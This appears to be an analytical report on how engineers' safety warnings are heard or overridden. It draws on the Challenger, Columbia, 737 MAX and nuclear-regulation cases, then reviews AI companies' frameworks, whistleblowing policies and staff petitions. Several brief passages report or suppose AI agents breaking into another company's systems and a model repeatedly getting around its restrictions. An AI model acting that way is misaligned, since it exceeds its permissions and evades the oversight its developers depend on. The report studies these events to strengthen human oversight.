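The definition of high reliability is also weak. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. But an organisation could complete 30,000 operations without a disaster even if its true failure rate were about 1 in 10,000, which at 100 operations a day would mean a disaster about every 100 days.

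Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's view that complexity and coupling matter, but object that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or build in more time to respond. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US government health agency, describes it as holding that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever steps people take. On that reading, a plant that has run safely for forty years could still have its accident later.

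AI development is complex, but much of it is not tightly coupled. At OpenAI in 2026, the server failed more than a month after the agents' message board was first seen, and a company can usually pause a test without causing harm. Pausing a test is closer to waving off an aircraft than to shutting down a damaged reactor, though an agent that has already broken into another company's systems may leave much less time to respond.

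### Challenger

The space shuttle launched with two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections against hot gas. On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters expected unusual cold in Florida for Challenger's launch the next morning, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly.

The engineers presented their case to NASA by teleconference, and Thiokol advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, during which two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued their case again. A senior executive told the vice president for engineering to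 take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven aboard died.

The engineers knew of the danger, and the managers had the power to act on it. One of the Marshall managers had said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol almost had a veto. But Thiokol's managers controlled it, and NASA was their customer. Concentrated authority failed at two points. Managers overruled the engineers who understood the joint, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard of Thiokol's original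 advice.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan complicated this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found O-ring damage after a flight in 1981. They analysed it, judged that the joint still had a safety margin and approved further flights. When later flights came back with worse damage, they and their managers repeatedly widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed. In her view, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules, which demanded numerical evidence that the engineers did not have that evening. Thiokol's own engineers had also taken part in accepting the earlier damage, so workplace-level oversight had weakened years before managers overruled the engineers.

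Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, which made the risk easier to accept. Dulac and colleagues write that decision-makers expected the shuttle to survive a cold launch even if the primary ring failed. But the cold affected both rings, the kind of shared failure that Sagan warned about in nuclear security.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what earlier disasters can teach AI developers, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) put more weight than Vaughan does on the pressures at NASA and Thiokol. They conclude that permission to dissent was not enough, because dissenters also need protected channels, standing and a real ability to affect the decision. Both accounts can be right, since the engineers had helped make the risk look normal, and those who later changed their minds had no power to stop the launch.

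### Columbia

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Film showed the impact but was too blurred to reveal the damage. The engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The accident investigation board later identified three requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked for anyone with a formal requirement for them. She found no one, did not speak to the engineers assessing the damage, and had the requests cancelled on January 22. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. On February 1 hot gas entered the damaged wing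 as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Unlike Challenger's engineers, these engineers only suspected that the danger was serious, and managers controlled the means of checking. The board observed that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of requiring managers to show that it was safe. The engineers needed the photographs themselves to prove that the photographs were necessary. An AI engineer would be in the same position if she asked for another week of testing because a model had behaved oddly, and her manager first demanded proof that the model was dangerous.

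Central control failed here because one manager could stop the inquiry and the chain of command discouraged appeals. Poor organisation lower down also contributed, because the requests went through several informal routes and Ham could not easily see who wanted the images or why. A recognised internal channel would have made the requests harder to dismiss. After the accident, NASA created a technical authority separate from its programme managers. Photographs might not have saved the crew, but the board concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been possible, though risky, if NASA had found the damage early enough.

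NASA had also grown used to flying with unsolved problems. According to Dulac and colleagues, foam had been falling off the tank for two decades, and more than 3,000 waivers allowed the shuttle to fly despite unresolved problems with its more than 4,000 most critical components. Management said that safety came first, but before the accident NASA issued its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a deadline in the construction of the International Space Station. Many shuttle workers were contractors, who risked their firm's relationship with NASA if they brought bad news.

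### Boeing 737 MAX

The state had handed much of its own checking to Boeing's engineers. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed differently on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft set off MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

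The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. By the time of the MAX, Boeing itself appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorized representatives", and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

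Some of the representatives saw the problems that later caused the crashes, or evidence of those problems, but the committee found no sign that they told the FAA.

| When | What Boeing's representatives knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Staff feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system |
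| 2015 | One representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| 2016 | One representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing made minor changes and found no real violation of its requirements |
| 2015–2018 | Several knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing kept its assumptions about how fast pilots would react; federal guidance assumed four seconds |

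Boeing disputed the committee's reading of the 2013 meeting. The representatives often broke no rule by staying silent, because none required them to pass on such concerns. They also depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

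The FAA's own engineers had a similar problem with their managers, who sided with Boeing against them over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned against a plan to replace early checks with audits after certification, which they thought would probably miss unsafe features. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 69% of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed the concerns would go unaddressed. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

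The failure in this case lay in how the FAA delegated its oversight. Company engineers knew of the dangers, but only the FAA and Boeing's managers could act on them. The FAA had given the engineers a public duty to check Boeing's work, but Boeing controlled their careers and most of their access to the FAA. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing without anyone's agreement, whereas the representative who asked about the sensor had to persuade colleagues who had a schedule to meet. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

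The Boeing case is also evidence against a simple version of crowding out. If state-level oversight mainly made engineers less vigilant, they should have caught and fixed more problems as the FAA withdrew. Some did ask the right questions, but the FAA's withdrawal left them with less support from outside the company. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. State-level and workplace-level oversight complemented each other here, and both weakened together. The account comes from the committee's Democratic staff, who wanted Congress to tighten the law, but much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and test records.

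Congress responded in 2020 by requiring an expert panel to review safety at such companies. The panel examined 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in 2024, reports that Boeing had reorganised how it managed its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still punish a representative through salary decisions or furlough rankings. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them, and senior management saw the safety culture differently from the rest of the company. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but staff found them complex and constantly changing.

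The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing. An AI company that lets its engineers certify models on a regulator's behalf would face the same problem as Boeing, because it would still pay those engineers' salaries even if it banned retaliation and moved them into a separate department.

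### The Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power began as a government project. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and weapons plants of the Manhattan Project, along with their secrecy. A 1954 law allowed private companies to build reactors and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety.

The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a company planned an experimental reactor, Fermi, near Detroit. The commission's committee of outside safety experts advised that too little was known to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commission approved construction anyway and withheld the committee's letter. After a dissenting commissioner revealed the advice, Congress made the committee permanent by law and required it to publish its reports. The reactor partly melted down in 1966. Dulac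 and colleagues trace that accident to a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature, which broke loose and blocked the coolant. The accident shows that the committee's doubts about how much anyone knew were reasonable, but not that it had foreseen the fault.

A larger dispute followed in the early 1970s over whether emergency cooling would work if a reactor lost its normal coolant. In small-scale tests, the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. Engineers at the commission's own laboratories doubted its safety criteria, but many of their doubts became public only at long hearings where outside critics questioned the commission's witnesses. The commission then tightened the rules. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory until he lost the post in 1973, had pressed for more attention to safety. He later recalled a powerful congressman telling him that it might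 be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety.

In these disputes the technical experts had doubts, and the commissioners had the power to act on them. Concentrating authority in one commission failed because the people judging the risk also had to make the industry succeed. This conflict of interest is much better documented than any harm it caused the public, so the case is stronger evidence about suppressed dissent than about accidents. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate agency.

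Separation did not by itself make the regulator listen to its staff. James Creswell, an inspector there, had worried for more than a year about a 1977 incident at an Ohio plant, where a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. He finally reached two commissioners in March 1979. Six days later, a similar accident began at Three Mile Island. The regulator set up a formal process for staff dissent in 1980.

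Of the four cases, the Atomic Energy Commission is most like a national AI project that would both develop the technology and judge its safety. The cooling dispute became public because private companies were applying for licences, which meant outsiders could ask questions at a hearing. A secret AI project that granted no licences would have no such hearing unless the law created one.

### Hindsight and selection

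Accident reports make warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely than other people did, and they found different facts relevant. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed reads every memo about O-rings as a warning, but the managers who received those memos were also reading about many other parts that might fail. Vaughan tried to avoid this bias by following what people knew at each stage, which is one reason the managers look less reckless in her account than in others.

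Investigators study accidents but rarely the occasions when nothing went wrong, which creates selection bias. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 risky decisions and its engineers object to 200 of them. Four of those 200 end in disaster, as do four of the other 800. An investigator who examines the eight disasters finds that warnings were ignored in half of them and concludes that managers should have listened. The managers remember 196 warnings that came to nothing. Both overlook that the risk of disaster was 2% when engineers objected and 0.5% when they did not. If heeding an objection would prevent the disaster, a delay is worthwhile whenever the disaster would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay.

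The Challenger engineers made the same mistake the night before the launch. They looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage using only the flights with damage, and because damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather, the link looked weak. The presidential commission included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. The undamaged flights would have given the engineers the numerical evidence NASA was demanding.

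The same correction weakens the case against delegation at Boeing. According to the report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation was therefore common in a very safe industry. The committee investigated only Boeing, so it could not say whether representatives at other manufacturers had more independence or had just been luckier. A better study would include cases in which an engineer's objection led managers to cancel a launch or redesign a part. Such cases leave few records, because commissions are appointed to investigate accidents.

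### Lessons for AI developers

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes of other dangerous industries because they think of safety as a property of the model. A model can pass every test and still cause harm because of how people connect it to other systems or respond to its mistakes. MCAS, for instance, worked as designed when it received a false reading. A central safety office that examined only test scores would miss such failures, and so would an engineer who saw only her own part of the system.

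The paper's most useful proposal for engineers is that leaders should agree in advance which concerns will stop the work. Large internet companies already do something like this to keep their services running. Engineers and executives agree on how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually overrule the limit, but only through a deliberately burdensome process that includes a written review. Such a rule would have helped at NASA, where engineers had to win the argument about cold weather the night before a launch. However, it works only while leaders stand by it. Kroll and colleagues accept that companies may need pressure from regulators when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

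Changing a test after a bad result can defeat the purpose of an agreed limit. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found through its own models that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank. It responded by changing the modelling assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could do the same by raising the score at which it considers a model dangerous. Appointing an official critic may also achieve little. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others regarded the criticism as a formality.

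Holding people responsible for what they can't control can be worse than holding no one responsible. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a person in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, though the automated system had failed as well. Kroll and colleagues argue that the driver took the blame for the failure of a larger system. An engineer who signs off work done mostly by an AI could likewise be blamed for a failure she had little chance of preventing.

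Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating safety culture as an operating system that managers can install. Culture affects whether a junior employee feels entitled to challenge a senior one, but the challenge succeeds only if the organisation will accept a loss to avoid a disaster. The FAA panel that reviewed Boeing relied on a more optimistic view from the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that an organisation can engineer a safety culture by assembling its essential components. Reason also thought that such a culture emerges gradually, through practical measures and collective learning, so the two views are closer than they sound. Boeing had adopted all five of Reason's components, but the panel found their implementation inadequate and confusing. This finding supports the warning, at least against the belief that adopting the right components is enough.

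The paper is a limited guide to the most advanced AI. It draws mostly on disasters, so it has the selection problem described above, and it doesn't measure how much any of its proposals would reduce risk. It also deliberately sets aside dangers from hypothetical future systems to concentrate on AI that people already use. Engineers worried about an unreleased model can use its advice on dissent and on agreeing limits in advance, but they can learn less from past failures about where to set those limits than NASA could, since NASA knew how cold its earlier launches had been.

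## What AI companies' governance documents and staff surveys show

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes how they will find and control the most severe risks from their models. Some also publish their rules for how staff may report concerns. These documents record where a warning should go and who may overrule it. There is much less evidence on whether engineers know about these rules or trust them.

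### Who approves training and release

SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The table uses its findings for six companies. These findings are based on 2025 versions of the frameworks, and several companies, including Anthropic, have since revised theirs.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who advises or challenges them | What reaches the board |
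|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | The Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff and outside experts, when asked | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Little or nothing specified | Little or nothing specified |
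| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts, "where relevant" | Little or nothing specified |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Internal audit, though its scope is unclear | Little or nothing specified |
| xAI | Unclear | Little or nothing specified | Little or nothing specified |

The four companies that name a decision-maker all name executives, and none gives a separate safety group the power to block a release. OpenAI comes closest, but its Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee and only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, recommends ending leadership's power to override the group. A veto would help only if the group's members were willing to use it against the leaders who appoint them.

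The next check at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said that the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Altman has left the committee. Its members also sit on the company's board, which since OpenAI's restructuring has included investors who receive a share of the profits, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune.

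Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who might review a dangerous model. An earlier version named three internal councils, so an engineer who read it knew which bodies to approach. The 2025 version replaced those names with the "appropriate governance function". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute also found no procedure at xAI connecting a breach of a risk threshold to the decision to deploy.

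Microsoft's framework is unusual in mentioning independent internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, scored zero on it. In corporate governance, an internal audit team checks whether the company's risk management works, and it reports to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such a team could give an AI company's board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He concedes that senior management can capture the team.

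Companies have also given their leaders more discretion over when to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approach dangerous limits, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Anthropic at least published extensive reasons when it removed its pledge in February 2026. Engineers who want a pause can therefore no longer point to a written promise and have to persuade executives that the danger justifies falling behind a rival.

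### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic divides authority over its executives between a trust and its founders. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

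Public shareholders will have almost no way to force the company to release a model faster. That may protect an objecting engineer from investors, but not from the founders, several of whom run the company.

Anthropic's trust is the main check on the company's leaders. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the trustees received the report on a model's safeguards, with any staff feedback, before the company released the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The trust can influence Anthropic's long-term behavior by choosing directors, but this is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

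### What the reporting policies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other leading developer. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs as of January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. It has campaigned for companies to publish these policies, and one responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

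OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. They can report anonymously through a line that lets OpenAI ask follow-up questions without learning who they are, and they may go to a government agency without telling the company. The policy bans obvious retaliation, such as demoting someone or reducing their responsibilities, and subtler forms, such as isolating them. However, its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This may leave a gap, since one way managers at Boeing could still punish engineers was through pay decisions.

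OpenAI handles reports of AI safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, has an investigator interview those involved, and normally gives the employee an update within 30 days. If an employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is the case, or pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no set deadline.

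An engineer might report that a model keeps getting around its restrictions and that an executive who knows all the facts has decided to carry on. The compliance team could close the case because the right person made the decision, without anyone testing whether the executive was right. A dissent process would have to examine and answer the engineer's technical argument, which this procedure does not require. The procedure is better suited to failures of communication like the one during OpenAI's security incident in July 2026, though someone would still have had to use it.

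An engineer may also struggle to predict which procedure will apply. Under OpenAI's policy, an intentional breach of the company's safety policies is misconduct, but "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is an example of a safety concern. If she sees the company skip a required test, she may not know whether that was intentional.

AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and judged that it significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It praised the new deadlines, although these appear only in the misconduct procedure. It also found that the policy gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the board's committee. The compliance team therefore decides whether the board hears about a safety concern, unless the employee finds another way to reach a director. AIWI could not tell how independent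 that team is of the company's lawyers and executives.

Anthropic says its staff have three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the company's safety commitments. AIWI explained in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. Both are co-founders, so an employee who thinks the founders have broken the company's rules would be reporting to a founder.

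Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its policy works through internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, no other leading AI company had publicly made that promise. During a review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic had also informally shared some information on how often staff used its system. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to report such figures to the board, staff or the public.

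The number of reports alone would be as hard to interpret as the error counts in the hospitals Edmondson studied. The share of reports made anonymously would be more informative. If that share rose after a company centralised its safety decisions, it would suggest that staff had become less willing to put their names to a warning.

### How outside groups rate the documents

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

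Anthropic scored highest with only 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap is larger for governance alone, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Low governance scores are therefore hard to attribute to the novelty of AI, since other AI companies had already written down better practices.

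Two of the criteria bear most directly on engineers. One is risk culture, on which eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for measures such as safety drills and interviews in which engineering teams describe early warning signs of risk. These interviews do not depend on an engineer deciding to come forward. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory security training and xAI for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

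Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% on speak-up culture. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%, OpenAI scored 25%, and most of the others scored 10% or less.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) rated the quality of whistleblowing policies separately in November 2025. Its July 2026 index then graded nine companies on their governance and accountability, which includes company structure as well as whistleblowing. The results conflict with SaferAI's:

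| Company | Speak-up culture in 2025 framework | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (November 2025) | Governance and accountability (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 4.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 4.8 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or less | 4.9 | C- |
| Meta | 25% or less | 2.2 | D+ |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| Microsoft | 75% | Not rated | Not rated |

Much of the conflict arises because companies put their promises in different documents, and SaferAI counted only those in the safety framework. xAI scored well because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of an imminent threat. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but does not promise protection from retaliation. The policy itself does, but SaferAI gave no credit for it. If OpenAI copied that promise into its framework, its score would rise without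 its engineers gaining any protection.

The Future of Life Institute considered more kinds of evidence, but its policy scores are also hard to use as a measure of safety culture. Google scored highest overall even though it received 2 out of 10 for how easily the people its policy covers could find it. Anthropic received zero for accessibility because it had not yet published a policy, and OpenAI has since replaced the policy the institute rated.

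The July 2026 index gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but concluded that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. An engineer at Meta who knew how the company had treated critics would have good reason to trust the policy less.

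Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2025) knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic between the institute's summer and winter 2025 reviews. This is weak evidence of a good culture, because a company where nobody dared to speak would have the same record. The July 2026 index gave the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek more basic advice, recommending that each establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

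### What staff know and trust

The Future of Life Institute also surveys AI companies, including 16 questions on whistleblowing. The companies fill in the survey themselves, so the results show what managers say about their policies. Even if a company describes a policy accurately, its engineers may never have heard of it.

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. It has also worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says the survey asks which concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they use. It plans to publish a report but does not intend to rank the companies.

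The survey's design favours candour over precision, so respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. AIWI tries to keep out impostors by recruiting through channels where it can judge who is likely to reply, and by asking questions that only insiders could easily answer. Its privacy promises may not reassure a wary engineer, because it promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page but also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

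Even genuine answers could mislead if few people reply. If 200 of a company's 2,000 engineers respond and 120 of them distrust the reporting channel, that is 60% of respondents, but the share of all engineers could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on what the other 1,800 think. People with a grievance may be keener to reply, while the most frightened may not dare to. The results could still show which obstacles exist, since even one engineer's report that she could not find the anonymous form identifies a problem the company can fix.

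Older research suggests that engineers often cannot fix the ethical problems they notice. Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified in their own work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Financial insecurity and employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need more collective power, not just more help in recognising problems. The participants worked in many kinds of organisation on five continents, so the study is weak evidence of how common such experiences are at the companies building the most advanced AI. It also predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies.

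*Who Governs the Builders?*, a newer study from the University of Manchester, similarly found that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture prevents them from acting. The study is part of a doctoral project, and the researchers plan to test the findings in a larger survey of a broader population of engineers.

Both studies cover ethical problems in general, which may be easier to discuss than a danger in an unreleased model. But their findings make it doubtful that a clearer reporting form would be enough. An engineer has little reason to fill in the form, whoever receives it, if she expects her manager's incentives to decide the outcome.

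Staff may also have good reason to distrust internal channels. AIWI reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the SEC in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, and that people who had done so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not. The figures describe different groups, however, and they are better evidence for anonymity than against internal channels, because an employer cannot easily punish someone when it does not know that she has gone to a regulator.

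An AI company could ask its engineers whether they feel comfortable reporting a concern and whether they believe anyone would address it, the two questions that the FAA's safety staff answered. It could also ask whether they know where to report. It would need to publish the response rate and break the answers down by team, because some teams may be far more open about mistakes than others. It would have to combine teams so small that individual respondents could be identified, or the people with the most to report might not answer.

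## Cases of AI company staff raising safety concerns, 2018 to 2026

AI companies publish almost no figures on how often their staff object or what happens afterwards, so the public record consists mostly of open letters, resignations, dismissals and leaks. This record overrepresents conflict, because if an engineer reports a danger and her manager fixes it, neither has a reason to tell a journalist. Public cases can't show how often objections succeed, but they show what staff tried, how companies responded and how much outsiders could check.

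### Google and OpenAI before the summer of 2026

In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to video from military drones. They wrote an open letter, raised the issue at staff meetings and planned protests online, and Google eventually said it would let the contract lapse. Andrias writes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that employees across the industry learned from this that they had real power if they acted together. The 2018 campaign won on only one contract, but in April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, which they called the only way to guarantee that Google would have no part in harms such as mass surveillance.

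OpenAI's staff used their collective power very differently in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, most of them backed him and helped bring him back. They may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but many also held a stake in the company, which might have collapsed. The case challenges the view that staff are more cautious than their leaders, because staff pressure defeated the board, which was responsible for oversight at the leadership level.

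The following April, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on keeping future superhuman AI under control. He says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

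OpenAI also put pressure on departing employees. In 2024 it asked Daniel Kokotajlo to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Terms like these silence former employees, who would otherwise be freest to talk because they no longer have a job to lose.

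In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

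In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the allegation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that her coworkers could not rule it out.

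### The Hugging Face break-in and the petition

OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss how to respond, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly, The Irish Times reports.

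On July 28, employees of these and other companies launched a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition made it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

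The petition asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. By September it had 1,386 signatures, including 394 from OpenAI employees. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies.

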